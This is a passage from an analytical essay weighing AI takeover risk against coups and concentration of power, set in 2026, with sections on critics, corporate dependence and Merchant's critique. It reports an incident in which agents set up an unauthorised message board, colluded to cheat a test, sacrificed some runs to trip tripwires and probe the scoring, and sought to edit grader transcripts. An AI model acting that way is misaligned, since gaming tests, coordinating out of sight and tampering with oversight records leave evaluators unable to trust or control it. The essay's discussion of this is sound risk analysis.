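which gives an *a* of about 0.68. Someone who puts *a* at 0.75 gets a 12.5% risk of AI takeover and about a 17% risk of extreme concentration. If bad news about models lowers her estimate to 0.6, the risks become 20% and about 14%. Misalignment has moved into first place, although she hasn't changed her mind about executives or presidents.

If she also decides that superintelligence is twice as likely to arrive within ten years, both risks for that period double and their order stays the same. Faster progress changes the order only if it affects one risk more than the other. It could leave less time to fix a model's goals, which lowers *a*, or give the leader a bigger advantage, which raises the 23%. Researchers expect both effects, but nobody has measured which is larger.

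The bad news from the summer of 2026 is the kind that would lower *a*. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up without permission, while trying to cheat on a test. As Burg and Jekielek describe it, some agents concluded that taking part in the cheating had "poisoned" them. Other agents then recruited them to end their own runs and set off tripwires, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. Agents also looked for ways to edit the transcripts that the graders would read.

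Christiano argues that this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, lacking mainly the ambition to take over completely and the view of humans as obstacles. He attributes the behaviour to training that leads models to pursue high scores. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think any of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

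No comparable event supported the concern about coups, since nobody had caught an executive planting a loyalty in a model. When Kokotajlo and Christiano emphasised misalignment that autumn, they had new evidence to cite. That evidence also reversed Davidson's tactical argument. In 2025 he had thought the risk of coups might persuade people who were not persuaded by the evidence for misalignment, but by October 2026 the evidence for misalignment was more persuasive.

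The attack can't explain every ranking, though, because MacAskill and Moorhouse put AI takeover first more than a year before it, and Amodei put misalignment first six months before it. The attack explains the louder warnings better than the order of the lists.

Other causes have little to do with evidence. 80,000 Hours revised its list in June 2025 as part of a new strategy to publish more about making the arrival of human-level AI go well, so it would probably have covered more AI problems anyway. Amodei describes a change in fashion, from a peak of worry about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 to a period when AI's opportunities drove many political decisions, though he thought the danger had grown closer during that time.

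### Critics who reject the choice

Some people think both concerns rest on a mistaken assumption. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the beginning of Good's feedback loop. Others liken it to the move from paper to spreadsheets or from machine code to modern programming languages, which made work faster without helping anyone seize power.

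Some of the academics Field and colleagues interviewed were similarly sceptical, and one participant worried that talking about an intelligence explosion in academic circles could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Staff at the leading companies said their employers encouraged such discussions. Each group thought the other was biased. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also chose to work there, and investors reward bold forecasts. Academics have watched decades of AI promises fail, and peer reviewers reward criticism.

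If the sceptics are right about speed, the first premise fails, and coups that depend on a sudden lead become much less likely. Private companies could still gain a great deal of power. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in The Indian Express, argue that this is already happening, as governments, armies and universities increasingly depend on a few firms for computing power, cloud services, data and models. They cite Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing, and has published a 22-point manifesto on national purpose and military power.

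In Sharma and Monalisa's view, public authority works more and more through systems that private firms build, which affects what officials can see, predict and enforce, but companies aren't replacing the state. Voters can't remove the people who decide how fast to develop AI or how much risk others must accept, the way they can remove a government. Sharma and Monalisa also object that the public had to learn about dangers inside Anthropic from a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned.

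The power a company gains when a government depends on its AI is ordinary corporate power, and it requires neither a software explosion nor secretly loyal robots. It differs from the danger Davidson describes because a ministry can still regulate its supplier, pay a competitor or build its own system, however slowly and expensively, while a successful coup might leave none of these options. But dependence makes some of the coup scenarios easier, because a company that already supplies the army has less left to do. People who dismiss superintelligence therefore still have reason to support using several suppliers and keeping important systems under public control.

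Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, asks who benefits from stories about all-powerful AI. He points out that stories have attracted money to the field from the beginning. The computer scientist John McCarthy said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" to get funding for a 1956 summer study after a duller proposal had failed. By September 2026, two stories were competing. President Trump's was that AI is an instrument of American dominance that nobody should restrain. The other was that AI may soon exterminate humanity, which Merchant says the heads of the AI companies have themselves promoted. He thinks the second story is winning, and that it leaves Anthropic and OpenAI poised to make enormous profits.

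A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of who gained from talking about it, and METR and Redwood Research, which don't sell AI models, investigated the attack. Merchant's criticism would also apply to the coup literature, which likewise assumes that the companies are about to build something powerful enough to conquer a country.

But he gives a reason to be careful about reading the autumn of 2026 as a change in expert opinion. The companies can present themselves as the ones who will fix a disobedient machine, but if the danger is an obedient one, their own executives are among those who might misuse it. If commercial interests shaped the debate, loss of control would get more attention than concentration of power, and it did. The Hugging Face attack would also have shifted attention toward loss of control.
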